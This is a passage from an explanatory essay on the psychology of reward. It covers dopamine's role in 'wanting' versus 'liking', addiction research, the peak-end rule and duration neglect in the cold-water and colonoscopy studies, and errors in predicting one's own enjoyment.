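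The theory explains relapse better than the older view that people keep taking drugs to escape withdrawal. Many people relapse months after their withdrawal symptoms have ended, and cocaine can be very addictive although its withdrawal symptoms are fairly mild. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to relieve distress, but they deny that this is the main problem in addiction.

Another rival theory is that addiction is a habit. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking, without noticing that he had finished his apple and lit a cigarette. A habit like this can make someone pursue something without wanting or liking it, so it could be mistaken for "wanting" without "liking". But habit doesn't explain how a person with no money raises some, finds a dealer and negotiates a purchase, which takes planning and a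 strong motive.

The best direct evidence about wanting and liking in addiction comes from a ten-year study of drinkers. Those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it "remained high and stable". Some critics had objected to Robinson and Berridge's theory because drug users often continue to enjoy their drugs. Robinson and Berridge reply that the theory never required pleasure to fall, though they accept some of the blame for the misunderstanding because a figure in their 1993 paper showed it falling. On their account, an addicted drinker may enjoy drinking very much, but the desire to drink has grown out of proportion to the enjoyment.

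Some people take drugs that they remember as unpleasant. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')* (Badiani, Caprioli and De Pirro, 2019) describes a study of people at a clinic in Rome who had misused both heroin and cocaine for an average of about 15 years. The researchers showed them a square divided by pleasure and arousal and asked them to choose the quarter that matched how each drug had made them feel. Almost two thirds reported that cocaine had been mainly unpleasant in certain settings, although they had used it willingly. These are remembered utilities, and people who are ashamed of an addiction may remember it as worse than it was.

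Most of the original evidence for sensitization came from amphetamine and cocaine, and critics doubt that the theory covers heroin. One group of researchers gave people addicted to heroin a 50 mg dose while scanning their brains. The drug made them euphoric but caused no measurable release of dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that these people were taking methadone and were scanned 24 hours after a dose of it, when tolerance can hide sensitization. They add that the scans are insensitive. In another study, morphine changed the scanner's signal by 8–9% in people who had used opioids but weren't dependent. Even that small change may reflect a large rise in dopamine, because earlier work found that dopamine had to rise fivefold to change the signal by 10%.

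Robinson and Berridge concede that there is little human evidence on opioids and dopamine, and that it is somewhat contradictory. They have more evidence about cues. In many studies, pictures and other reminders of opioids activate the nucleus accumbens in users, and in one study the response was stronger in people whose craving changed more. The heroin scans are therefore a problem for the first step of the theory but support the third. If people can feel euphoric without a detectable rise in dopamine, dopamine is unlikely to be what makes heroin pleasant.

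It is less clear how far the theory extends beyond drugs. Robinson and Berridge now think some people become sensitized to gambling, food or sex without taking drugs. Sassover, Kushnir and Weinstein (2024), in *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour*, found only partial support. People with compulsive sexual behaviour reported wanting when they saw explicit films, but more explicit films didn't make them want more. Films that put them in a bad mood reduced their craving for pornography, contrary to what the researchers expected of an addiction.

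### When dopamine does change pleasure

The most direct challenge to the separation comes from a study of music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) tested 27 healthy people. Each person took levodopa (L-dopa), which raises dopamine, in one session; risperidone, which blocks it, in another; and an inactive pill in the third. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which pill was which. According to a summary with the same title from the University of Barcelona's Institute of Neuroscience, participants listened to their own favourite songs and to ten others by artists such as Katy Perry and One Direction. They rated their pleasure as each song played and again for the song as a whole, and said how much of their own money they would pay for it.

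Levodopa increased both pleasure and motivation, and risperidone reduced both. People on risperidone were also less able to feel chills, the shivers some people get at the best moments of a piece of music. If dopamine produced only "wanting", the drugs should have changed how much people would pay without changing what they felt.

A defender of the separation has some replies. Risperidone also blocks serotonin receptors, though that can't explain why levodopa had the opposite effect. The researchers also measured sweating, but this reflects arousal and can't separate excitement from pleasure. Listening to a favourite song involves waiting for the chorus, so anticipation may be part of the enjoyment in a way that it isn't for a drop of sugar water.

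Dopamine might also affect musical pleasure indirectly, through opioids. *Music, mental health, and immunity* proposes that music releases dopamine, which triggers opioid release in the accumbens. Separate evidence suggests that opioids are involved. Mallik, Chanda and Levitin (2017), in *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids*, gave people naltrexone, an opioid blocker, and found that it dulled both positive and negative emotions in response to music. In the brain-imaging study *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors*, a measure of opioid activity in the accumbens was related to how many chills people felt. If this explanation is right, dopamine is not itself the source of the pleasure, but changing a person's dopamine would still change how much they enjoy a song. The separation between wanting and liking would then be less clean than in the experiments with sugar.

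Pain is another exception. In the pain study, lowering dopamine with an amino acid drink made painful stimuli more unpleasant but not more intense. How bad something feels is part of experienced utility, so dopamine seems to affect at least the negative side of it.

The human experiment that most resembles the work on rats gave a mixed result. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption of social and nonsocial rewards*, Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020) gave 131 volunteers the dopamine blocker amisulpride, the opioid blocker naltrexone or a placebo. The rewards were chocolate milk and gentle strokes on the forearm. On each trial, the volunteers learned which reward was on offer and rated how much they wanted it. They then squeezed a handle, with a harder squeeze giving them a better chance of getting it. After receiving a reward, they rated how much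 they liked it. Electrodes on the face recorded the muscles used for frowning and smiling.

Amisulpride and naltrexone both reduced effort for food. People on the placebo squeezed at about 80% of their maximum strength, compared with 75% on amisulpride and 74% on naltrexone. Both drugs also made people frown more while they waited for food. During the reward itself, only naltrexone seemed to have an effect. People on the placebo smiled more at rewards they liked more, and people on naltrexone smiled less. The effect on smiling was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, although a second kind of analysis supported it.

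The results for facial reactions and effort fit Berridge's account fairly well, but the ratings don't. Neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards. The drugs may have affected "wanting" without affecting conscious desire. The dose of amisulpride was also fairly low, and Korb and colleagues acknowledge that their study could have missed small effects.

In a longer study, *Striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptor regulation of human reward processing and behaviour*, Osugo, Wall and colleagues (2025) gave healthy people amisulpride for seven days and a placebo for another seven. The total score on their symptom scale worsened by 4.6 points on amisulpride, but the only parts of the scale that changed significantly were reduced emotional expression and reduced speech. The scores for loss of pleasure and loss of motivation did not change significantly, so the study is poor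 evidence about either, although they summarise the result as a loss of motivation, pleasure and expression.

### Is there only one kind of value?

Rolls, who treats wanting and liking as two aspects of one reward value, thinks they rarely separate in a healthy brain. He argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, computes this value. When people eat a food until they are full, it stops being pleasant, and they make no effort to get it the next time someone offers it. Rolls argues that behaviour that continues after a reward has lost its value is usually a habit, and that habits involve little emotion.

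The human evidence fits this view well. The clearest separations come from people with Parkinson's disease, addictions or electrodes in their brains. Separation can also occur without a drug or device. People born without leptin, a hormone that signals fullness, crave food constantly, and their brains react strongly to food cues even after a meal, but leptin deficiency is also a disease. The best reply to Rolls is that some causes of separation are common. Alcohol and nicotine interfere with the dopamine system in a great many people outside the laboratory.

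Shenhav, in *The affective gradient hypothesis*, proposes that feelings are the only kind of value that drives action. At any moment a person has several possible futures in mind, such as finishing a grant application, missing the deadline or eating a muffin. Each comes with a feeling, which is stronger when the future seems more vivid or likely. People do whatever they expect to move them towards better feelings and away from worse ones. For instance, they might check their email because an unread message makes them uneasy.

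This gives a different explanation of why people take drugs they no longer enjoy. Suppose a smoker rates smoking a cigarette at 0 (neutral) and an unsatisfied craving at −4. Researchers who asked only how much he enjoys cigarettes might conclude that he wants something he doesn't like. But he feels 4 points better if he smokes, so he is still choosing what feels best. Shenhav argues that to find out what motivates someone, researchers need to ask how that person expects to feel if they act, if they don't act and if they do something else instead.

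That is a good objection to much of the evidence from addiction, but it doesn't explain where the craving comes from. If a sensitized dopamine system produces the craving, "wanting" creates the discomfort that smoking then relieves. The objection is also hard to apply to the cocaine users who pressed for a dose they couldn't feel, since they reported no feeling to gain or avoid.

Robinson and Berridge describe an even harder case in rats. Experimenters stimulated the amygdala whenever a rat came near a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats kept returning to touch it, and climbed over a barrier to do so. Shenhav could reply that the stimulation made the rod seem attractive in advance, and he leaves open how much motivated behaviour can continue without feelings. But so much freedom to suppose unreported feelings makes the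 theory difficult to test.

Even if Shenhav is right, decision utility and experienced utility can still differ. In his theory, people act on the feelings they expect (predicted utility), and their predictions can be wrong.

### What questionnaires measure

Much of the human research depends on asking people how much they want something and how much they like it. Suppose a researcher shows Anna a picture of a pizza and asks, "How much do you want this?" and "How much would you like it?" She isn't eating pizza, so she can answer the second question only by imagining how it would taste, and she may well answer the first the same way. The two ratings will then be close because both measure the pleasure she expects, or predicted utility.

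Eva Pool and her colleagues reviewed how researchers measure wanting and liking in people and found this problem in many studies. *Exploring wanting and liking during positive human-animal interactions* draws on their review to point out that motivation can come from expected pleasantness, which comes from past liking. Wanting and liking would therefore overlap somewhat even if researchers measured them perfectly.

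If the questions meant to measure wanting and liking are both about expected pleasure, the two will look inseparable even if they separate in the brain. Small differences in wording can also make them look separate when they aren't. When asked "How much do you want this now?", Anna may consider whether she is hungry, on a diet or short of money. A low answer might reflect any of these rather than incentive salience.

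Better studies measure liking while people are having the reward. *A randomized controlled trial investigating the effect of liraglutide on self-reported liking* recorded how people with obesity responded to a milkshake as they drank it, rather than to a picture of one. Effort is a better measure of "wanting" than a rating, especially effort in response to a cue. Korb and colleagues used both effort and ratings, and found drug effects on effort and facial muscles that did not appear in the ratings.

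### How often do the two come apart?

Nobody seems to have measured how often wanting and liking separate in an ordinary week. When people compare rewards, the two usually agree. In Korb and colleagues' experiment, people rated their wanting at 4.8 on average for the preferred reward and 1.1 for the other, and their liking at 5.0 and 1.8. Wanting and liking usually agree even in people with addictions. Badiani and colleagues report that drug users prefer to take heroin at home and cocaine elsewhere, and that they remember each drug as more pleasant in the setting where they prefer it.

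Wanting and liking can favor the same one of two things but may still differ on how much of it to have. The people who developed alcohol use disorder liked alcohol throughout, while their wanting grew stronger. A study that only compared alcohol with lemonade would have found nothing wrong.

Large and lasting separations probably affect only a minority of people. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of people who receive opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people with drug problems in their twenties stop without treatment in their thirties or forties, and Robinson and Berridge think many of them never became strongly sensitized.

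Brief separations are probably much more common. A cue made even Wyvell's undrugged rats work harder for sugar for a short time, and there is no obvious reason the smell of a bakery would affect people differently. The effect may last less than a minute, so a questionnaire at the end of the day would miss it. What most healthy people pursue is probably a fair guide to which things they enjoy more, but a worse guide to how much they enjoy them, particularly when a cue has just prompted the choice.

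## How do people's choices come apart from their enjoyment?

A cue can make people pursue something harder than its pleasure warrants, but people can also fail to choose what feels best when no cue is present. When Anna decides whether to go back to the restaurant, she has to rely on her memory of the last dinner and her prediction of the next, and both can be wrong in systematic ways. Kahneman and his colleagues studied memory first. They recorded how people felt during an episode, asked them to evaluate it afterwards, and worked out which moments the evaluation depended on.

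### Short films

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 people plotless film clips. Six of the 12 test clips were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had a short version of about half a minute and a long version about three times as long. Everyone saw half the clips in the short version and half in the long one. While a clip played, participants moved a sliding knob that lit green lamps for good feelings and red lamps for bad ones. When it ended, they marked on a 100-point line how much pleasure or displeasure it had given them overall.

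The pleasant films had an average rating of 50 in the short version and 53 in the version three times as long, a difference small enough to be chance. If people added up their moments of pleasure, the long version should have been rated much higher. The unpleasant films rose from 55 to 65 because, according to the knob readings, they felt worse the longer they ran, which gave the long versions worse peaks and endings. The sum of the peak and the ending correlated with the overall rating at 0.78 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. After Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for that sum, duration had almost no correlation with the rating for either kind of film. They call this duration neglect, meaning that an episode's length has little or no effect of its own on how people evaluate it later.

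Viewers watched a short or a long version of a film of waves breaking on a beach. They enjoyed the long version throughout, though less towards the end, but rated it 45, compared with 51 for the short version. Only 16 people saw each version, so the difference may be noise, but the extra minute of mild pleasure didn't raise the rating.

In a second experiment, 96 people ranked the films for use in a videotape for future viewers. For the unpleasant films, duration had a small but statistically significant effect on the rankings, even among people who didn't know in advance that they would have to rank them. Kahneman and colleagues later wrote that duration had no effect on these rankings, which is too strong.

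### Colonoscopies

Donald Redelmeier, a doctor in Toronto, and Kahneman looked for the same pattern in 101 patients having a colonoscopy. The patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during examinations that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. The average of their discomfort at the worst moment and over the last few minutes correlated at 0.67 with their later rating of the total pain. Duration correlated with that rating at only 0.03, so patients who had very long examinations remembered about as much pain as those who had short ones.

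Like the patients, the doctors who carried out the examinations gave little weight to duration. When the researchers asked them whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic, their answers correlated at 0.05 with the length of the procedure. An observer who gives one overall verdict may therefore repeat the patient's error. The observer who noted discomfort every minute avoided it because the notes also recorded how long the procedure lasted.

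These correlations can't establish that a better ending causes a better memory. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested whether it does in a randomised trial with 682 patients (*Memories of colonoscopy*, 2003). Near the end of each examination, the staff opened a sealed envelope that assigned the patient to normal or modified care. For modified care, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Nobody told the patients which group they were in.

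| Average, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Normal care | Modified care |
|---|---|---|
| Pain at the worst moment | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Pain over the whole examination | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Total discomfort as remembered afterwards | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Patients remembered less discomfort when the examination ended more gently, and the difference was about what the peak-end rule would predict. The average of the worst and last pain was 5.3 for normal care and 4.85 for modified care, a difference of 0.45, while remembered discomfort differed by 0.5. Average pain over the whole examination differed by only 0.2, so the ending seems to have affected memory more than its length would suggest.

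The correlation between duration and remembered discomfort was close to zero (0.01) even among patients who had no anaesthetic. Most of the patients had received midazolam, a sedative that can impair memory, but this result suggests that the drug doesn't fully explain why they took so little account of duration.

Redelmeier and colleagues ran the trial mainly to find out whether a better memory of a colonoscopy would bring more patients back for their next one. Over about five years, 53% of the modified group returned, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after they adjusted for the patients' history, their reason for the examination and what the doctor had found. Even then, the true increase in the odds of returning could have been anything from 2% to 96%. The trial is good evidence that endings affect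 memory, but weak evidence that they affect later choices. Whether patients return also depends on whether they need another colonoscopy.

### Choosing the longer trial

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports a cleaner test of choice, a laboratory experiment in which 32 male students each went through two trials. In the short trial, a student held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C. For most students this still hurt, but distinctly less. Half the students did the short trial first. All of them turned a dial throughout each trial to rate their pain from 0 to 14.

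The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32, or 69%, chose the long one.

The students' choices depended on whether the warming had eased their pain. Eleven students reported little or no drop in pain, and five of them chose the long trial. The other 21 reported a clear drop, from an average of 8.5 after 60 seconds to 4.4 at the end, and 17 of them chose the long trial.

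The figures for these 21 students show how much total utility and the peak-end rule can differ. Suppose for simplicity that their pain stayed at 8.5 for the first 60 seconds of both trials, then fell steadily to 4.4 in the long one. The short trial contains 60 × 8.5 = 510 units of pain, where a unit is one point on the dial for one second. The long trial contains the same 510 units plus 30 seconds at an average of 6.45, for a total of about 704.

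| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain | 510 | 704 |
| Average of the worst and last moments | 8.5 | 6.45 |
| Average of all moments | 8.5 | 7.8 |

The long trial has 38% more pain, but the peak-end rule predicts that people will remember it as about a quarter less bad.

Other explanations for the choice don't fit the evidence. The students took their hands out as soon as they could, so they weren't trying to prove their toughness. None of them described the last half-minute as pleasant. Relief was stronger after the short trial, which should have made that trial more attractive.

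Some students may not have noticed the extra time. Only 17 of the 32 correctly judged the long trial to be longer, while six thought it was shorter and nine saw no difference. But noticing made little difference to their choices, which correlated at 0.80 with which trial they remembered as more uncomfortable overall and at only 0.16 with which they thought had lasted longer. One student compared the durations after choosing and muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

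Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without the dial, in case recording pain had drawn attention to the last moments, and 24 of 37 new participants chose the long trial. Across both versions, 46 of 69 people, or two thirds, chose it. If people had chosen at random, about half would have picked it, so the preference is real but moderate. Even choosing at random would fail to minimise pain. In a similar experiment, people heard ten seconds of an unpleasant noise, and then the same noise followed by four quieter seconds. They tended to prefer to hear the longer version again, and they didn't learn to avoid it over ten choices.

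The preference for the long trial almost disappears when people see the records of a short and a long trial side by side, and nearly all of them choose the short one. Kahneman and his colleagues conclude that people know duration matters but don't think of it when they judge from memory. The preference a researcher would infer from the experiment therefore depends on the measure. It would be for the long trial if the researcher used the students' choices or asked them afterwards which trial had hurt more, but for the short trial if the researcher used the dial readings or a question that spelled out both trials.

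### How well has the peak-end rule held up?

Kahneman and his colleagues cautioned that their results came from short episodes that were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout, and that participants only endured or watched. Researchers have since tested the rule under many other conditions.

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis of 174 results, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's later evaluations, which is large for psychology. Duration had essentially no effect. However, the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and the end did.

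This last result changes what the other correlations mean, because the peak and the end are part of the average, and all three rise and fall together in a uniform episode. In Redelmeier's trial, average pain predicted memory better (0.56) than either peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) alone. The cold-water result also fits a plain average, since the long trial had lower average pain as well as a better ending. The best evidence that endings carry extra weight comes from the colonoscopy trial, where researchers changed the ending for randomly chosen patients, who then remembered the procedure more favorably than the change in average pain would explain.

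It is much better established that people don't add moments up. In *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe duration neglect as averaging where summing would usually be better. Whether memory averages two moments or all of them makes little difference to someone choosing between a short pain and a longer one, because an extra stretch of milder pain can make the episode seem better in both cases.

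The rule seems to hold when people are active. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports an experiment with a demanding mental task, in which the average, peak and end each helped predict how much effort and discomfort people remembered, but the total did not.

Evidence from small pleasures is less favourable to the peak-end rule. In an earlier study, children out trick-or-treating were happier with a chocolate bar than with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, tried to reproduce this with 988 people aged from 2 to 97. In their first experiment, people who received a Mars bar rated their satisfaction at 5.72 out of 7, and those who received a Mars bar and then a lollipop rated it at 5.76. Ending with the less attractive sweet didn't lower satisfaction. The result doesn't suggest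 that people sum their pleasures either, because the lollipop added almost nothing, although people who got only a lollipop were fairly pleased with it (4.53). The experiment is also an odd test of a rule about memory, since nobody ate the sweets before rating them and receiving a gift takes almost no time.

Days and weeks give a mixed picture:

- Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed 131,575 reports that 1,889 people made during their daily lives. Peaks and ends had a disproportionate influence on how people later judged their well-being over the whole period. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers worded the question and on whether they defined a peak as a moment, a day or a week.
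- Neubauer and colleagues (2020), in *How was your day?*, found that ratings at the end of a day agreed fairly well with the average of ratings made during it. People slightly overweighted the worst and the most recent bad feelings.
- *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research on three national samples in which the best predictor of how people rated a day was their average feeling, with each activity weighted by how long it took. How the day ended hardly mattered.

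The research on whole days suggests that when an episode contains many different activities, people take some account of how long each one lasted. This doesn't contradict duration neglect, because every day is equally long. The same review also reports that the peak-end pattern fades with time. Somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event, people begin to rely less on particular moments and more on what they know about events of that kind. Two months after her dinner, Anna may say it was lovely mainly because she believes that dinners at good restaurants are lovely.

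The peak-end rule is a good guide to how people will remember a colonoscopy that afternoon, but a poor one to how they will remember a year in a new job.

### Was the longer trial a mistake?

Judging that the students chose badly requires a standard for comparing whole episodes. One such standard is total utility, the sum of instant utility over an episode's length, but the cold-water case requires only the first two axioms behind the theory: adding a neutral period leaves the total unchanged, and making a moment feel better never lowers the total.

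1. Start with the short trial and add 30 seconds in which the student feels nothing good or bad. By the first axiom, the total stays the same.
2. Replace those neutral seconds with cold water. Every one of them now feels worse, so by the second axiom the total can't have risen.
3. The result is the long trial, which therefore can't be better than the short one.

This argument doesn't depend on a pain of 8 being twice as bad as a pain of 4, or on adding up pain ratings. Anyone who thinks the long trial was the better experience has to reject one of the two axioms, and both are hard to reject.

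The first two axioms aren't enough to determine whether a treatment that hurts at 8 for one minute is worse than one that hurts at 5 for two minutes. The third axiom is that replacing part of an episode with a better part improves the whole. Kahneman and colleagues use all three axioms to derive the sum over time. They first cut an episode into equal slices. The third axiom implies that which of two versions of a slice is better doesn't depend on the slices around it. It then follows from a known mathematical result that one can give each slice a score and rank episodes by adding the scores. The first axiom implies that ten seconds of a given pain surrounded by neutral time is equally bad wherever it falls, so the same scoring rule applies to every slice. Making the slices ever thinner turns the sum into an integral.

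Fredrickson and Kahneman offer a simpler reason to add up the pain of separate moments. Anyone who thinks that nine painful daily injections are worse than seven by the pain of the eighth and ninth has already accepted that the suffering of the whole course is the sum of the pain of each injection.

The argument depends mostly on the third axiom, which is plainly false for activities. Whether a strenuous walk is a better afternoon activity than reading depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. The axiom is plausible for feelings only because each moment's rating is supposed to include such effects already, so that the walk gets a lower rating after tennis. Anything missing from the ratings will also be missing from their sum.

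The theory also gives a minute of pleasure the same value whether it comes now or next year. Economists usually allow people to give less weight to the future, which makes sense for someone deciding today but less sense for someone judging the whole experience from outside. The difference matters for habits that bring brief pleasure and long discomfort. Suppose a drug gives 10 minutes at +8 and then 10 hours at −1. The total is 80 − 600 = −520. If the peak-end rule applied, the user would remember the episode as the average of 8 and −1, or +3.5. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that something like this explains why some people don't regret their addictions, but none of their experiments mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments.

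### Where does an episode end?

Daniel Read, a behavioural scientist at Warwick Business School, thinks the theory applies to very few real episodes. In *Back to Kahneman* (2024), he proposes two conditions that an episode must meet before we can use its total utility to judge whether it was better or worse than another.

A measure of experienced utility has to capture everything the person feels. A guest who is asked how happy she is at a party may report how much she is enjoying the party and leave out her worry about a medical test. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity.

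The episode also has to contribute the same amount to any life it might be part of. Most episodes don't, because they affect how people feel before and afterwards. A party is exciting to look forward to and can be pleasant to remember for years. In a talk, Kahneman described a man who said that a terrible screech at the end of a symphony recording had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman replied that it had ruined only the memory, since the man had already enjoyed almost all of the music. Read points out that remembering is an experience too. If the man is still annoyed a week later, that annoyance belongs in the sum.

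One could extend the episode to include such after-effects, but then there is no obvious place to stop short of the whole life. Read tried to think of an episode with no effects outside itself and couldn't. Even a painful colonoscopy doesn't qualify, because the memory of one he had as a student still makes him double up in fear. He provisionally concludes that there may be very few such episodes, or none.

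How much this matters depends on how large the after-effects are. The long cold-water trial contained about 194 more units of pain than the short one. To offset that, the worse memory of the short trial would have to cause a student about one point of discomfort for a little over three minutes. The memory of a cold hand is unlikely to do that, and the stronger relief after the short trial counts in that trial's favor. So the students who chose the long trial probably chose the worse experience.

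For the colonoscopy patients, by contrast, modified care added at most three minutes at an average pain of 1.7, equivalent to about one minute of pain at an intensity of five. Someone who dreads the memory for decades, as Read does, could easily suffer more than that from a bad ending. For such a patient, the longer procedure might have the higher total utility. If so, the patient would be right to prefer it, although Kahneman and colleagues expected few patients to accept extra pain just to improve a future memory.

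Read's objection is strongest for the choices that matter most, such as whether to take a job or have a child, because they change so much of what follows that nobody could measure them as separate episodes. But the students' choices still count against the assumption that people choose what feels best. They picked the trial they disliked less when they thought back on it, and weren't weighing future memories against present pain.

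### Mistaken predictions

People also have to choose between things they have never tried or have tried only briefly. To do this they must predict how they will feel, and Kahneman and colleagues argue that they are often bad at it. In two experiments, people couldn't predict how their taste for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or a piece of music would change if they ate or heard it repeatedly for a week. Few people know that familiarity alone often makes things more enjoyable. By contrast, the economist Gary Becker built models in which consumers correctly anticipate how their consumption will change their tastes.

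People often underestimate adaptation, the way feelings fade as people get used to a new situation. Most people are surprised to learn that paraplegics are not always miserable and that lottery winners are not especially happy. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people imagine the tragedy of *becoming* paraplegic and use it to judge the years of *being* paraplegic. Shoppers may similarly judge a purchase by the pleasure of getting it instead of the pleasure of having it. As with the peak-end rule, people making these errors judge a long period by a few vivid moments.

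Another source of error is the focusing illusion, the tendency to exaggerate the importance of whatever one is thinking about. David Schkade and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1998 with students in the Midwest and southern California. Some students rated how satisfied they were with their own lives. Others estimated the satisfaction of a student like themselves who lived in one of the two regions. Students in both places expected Californians to be more satisfied. The Californians were happier with their climate, but students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives overall.

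The comparison seems to have caused the error. A student in Ohio who thinks about California thinks of sunshine, because the weather is an obvious difference between the two places. But a student who lives in California spends most of the day thinking about classes, friends and money, which are much the same in Ohio. Someone who moved there for the weather would probably enjoy the weather, but the move would improve their life less than they had hoped. The study compared different people and didn't follow anyone who moved, so it can't show how movers would feel.

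The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson call the result of such errors "miswanting," which means wanting something that one won't like, or won't like as much as one expected. It doesn't require unusual motivation. Suppose Anna, while very hungry, orders a huge cake for next week's office party because she expects to eat three slices. She wants the cake because she predicts that she will enjoy it, but she predicts wrongly because she assumes she will be as hungry at the party as she is now.

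People usually know whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but they misjudge how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. These errors alone can lead to a bad choice. Someone deciding between a bigger house with a long commute and a smaller one near work can correctly predict that the space will be nice and the commute annoying, yet wrongly choose the bigger house because they overestimate how long they will enjoy the extra space.

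Better information should help with this kind of mistake. If Anna realised she would want only one slice, she would order a smaller cake. But better information would not help people who want something they already expect not to enjoy.

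## Is wanting the same thing as decision utility?

"Wanting" is one of several things that can make a person choose an outcome, and decision utility is the combined weight those things give the outcome. Berridge and Aldridge match "liking" with experienced utility and "wanting" with part of decision utility. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) names two other systems that work alongside "wanting", which are habit and cognitive wanting, or ordinary conscious desire.

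Suppose three people buy the same ice cream. The first smells fresh waffles as she passes the shop. The second decided yesterday to have one after work. The third buys one there every afternoon and barely notices doing it. An economist would infer much the same decision utility from each purchase, but only the first depended on "wanting" in Berridge's sense. "Wanting" can also occur without a purchase. If Anna feels a strong pull towards the dessert trolley but declines dessert, an observer couldn't infer that pull from her choice.

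"Liking" and experienced utility also differ. "Liking" can be unconscious, and experienced utility includes feelings such as boredom in a queue or back pain, where there is no reward to "like".

Treating the two pairs as synonyms leads to wrong explanations. The students who chose the longer cold-water trial picked the worse experience, so their decision utility differed from their experienced utility. Calling this "wanting" without "liking" would mean that they had a dopamine-driven urge to put a hand in cold water. A much simpler explanation is that they remembered the longer trial as less bad.

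### Three routes to a disappointing choice

Suppose Anna can end her meal with either dessert or cheese. Tonight she would enjoy the cheese at 5 and the dessert at only 3, and she knows how good the cheese is. She orders the dessert anyway. There are three ways this could happen:

| Route | Dessert as she remembers it | Dessert as she expects it | Dessert as it tastes | Why she orders it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
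| Misremembering | 8 | 8 | 3 | She remembers the last one as better than it was |
| Mispredicting | 3 | 8 | 3 | She thinks the new chef will have improved it |
| "Wanting" | 3 | 3 | 3 | The trolley goes past and she feels a strong pull |

If Anna misremembers or mispredicts her enjoyment, she still orders what she expects to enjoy most. But if she "wants" the dessert, she orders it even though she expects to enjoy the cheese more.

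Berridge and Aldridge call a decision rational as long as people choose what they expect to like best, so that decision utility equals predicted utility. They call it irrational only when decision utility is higher than predicted utility, meaning that someone pursues an outcome more than their expected enjoyment justifies.

The definition also allows inconsistent preferences, which many economists would call irrational. Berridge and Aldridge don't mind if someone prefers tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday. They accept any taste, however odd, and any honest mistake. A choice based on a false memory can be "mistaken, wrong, bad and regrettable" and still be rational in their sense.

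The cold-water students therefore made a mistake but weren't irrational, since they presumably expected a repeat of the longer trial to be less unpleasant. Berridge and Aldridge's example of irrationality is a person recovering from addiction who sincerely wants to stay off a drug and correctly predicts that the pleasure won't be worth the consequences, but relapses after encountering a cue for the drug.

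Their definition covers only choices that people make for pleasure. A man who visits his dying father may expect a miserable afternoon, but going is not irrational. An observer can call a choice irrational only if they know that the person wanted nothing from it except enjoyment, and neither the choice nor the expected enjoyment reveals that.

### Does a cue change what people expect?

The person who relapses may not have taken the third route. The cue might briefly make the drug seem better than it will be, which would be a misprediction.

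*Addiction as a disorder of belief* describes a theory of dopamine that fits this second interpretation. Dopamine neurons fire when something is better than expected, so they stop responding to a reward once an animal has learned to expect it. But addictive drugs raise dopamine directly. If the brain treats every dose as better than expected, the reward it predicts from the drug can keep rising long after the drug is no longer a surprise. The person would then be choosing rationally based on a badly wrong forecast.

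*The Addict in Us all* argues against describing the effect of dopamine as a change in belief. If experimenters stimulate a rat's dopamine while it eats a particular food, the rat forms a lasting desire for that food. On this account, the rat wants the food for its own sake, without coming to believe that the food will do it some good.

Berridge and Aldridge doubt that asking people with addictions would settle the matter, since people tend to explain their decisions by what they already believe. Wyvell's experiment doesn't settle it either. Amphetamine made rats press harder for sugar while a light was on, but the light might have made them expect unusually sweet sugar for 30 seconds at a time.

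Amy Tindell, working in Aldridge's laboratory, tried to separate expectation from "wanting" by recording from neurons in the ventral pallidum. Her rats heard a tone, then a click ten seconds later, and received a sugar pellet one second after that. A trained rat could predict both the click and the pellet from the tone, so the click added little information. But the rats were most eager at the click, poking their noses into the sugar dish much more than during the tone. Tindell's team reasoned that a rise in expectation should strengthen the neurons' response to the tone, while a rise in "wanting" should strengthen their response to the click.

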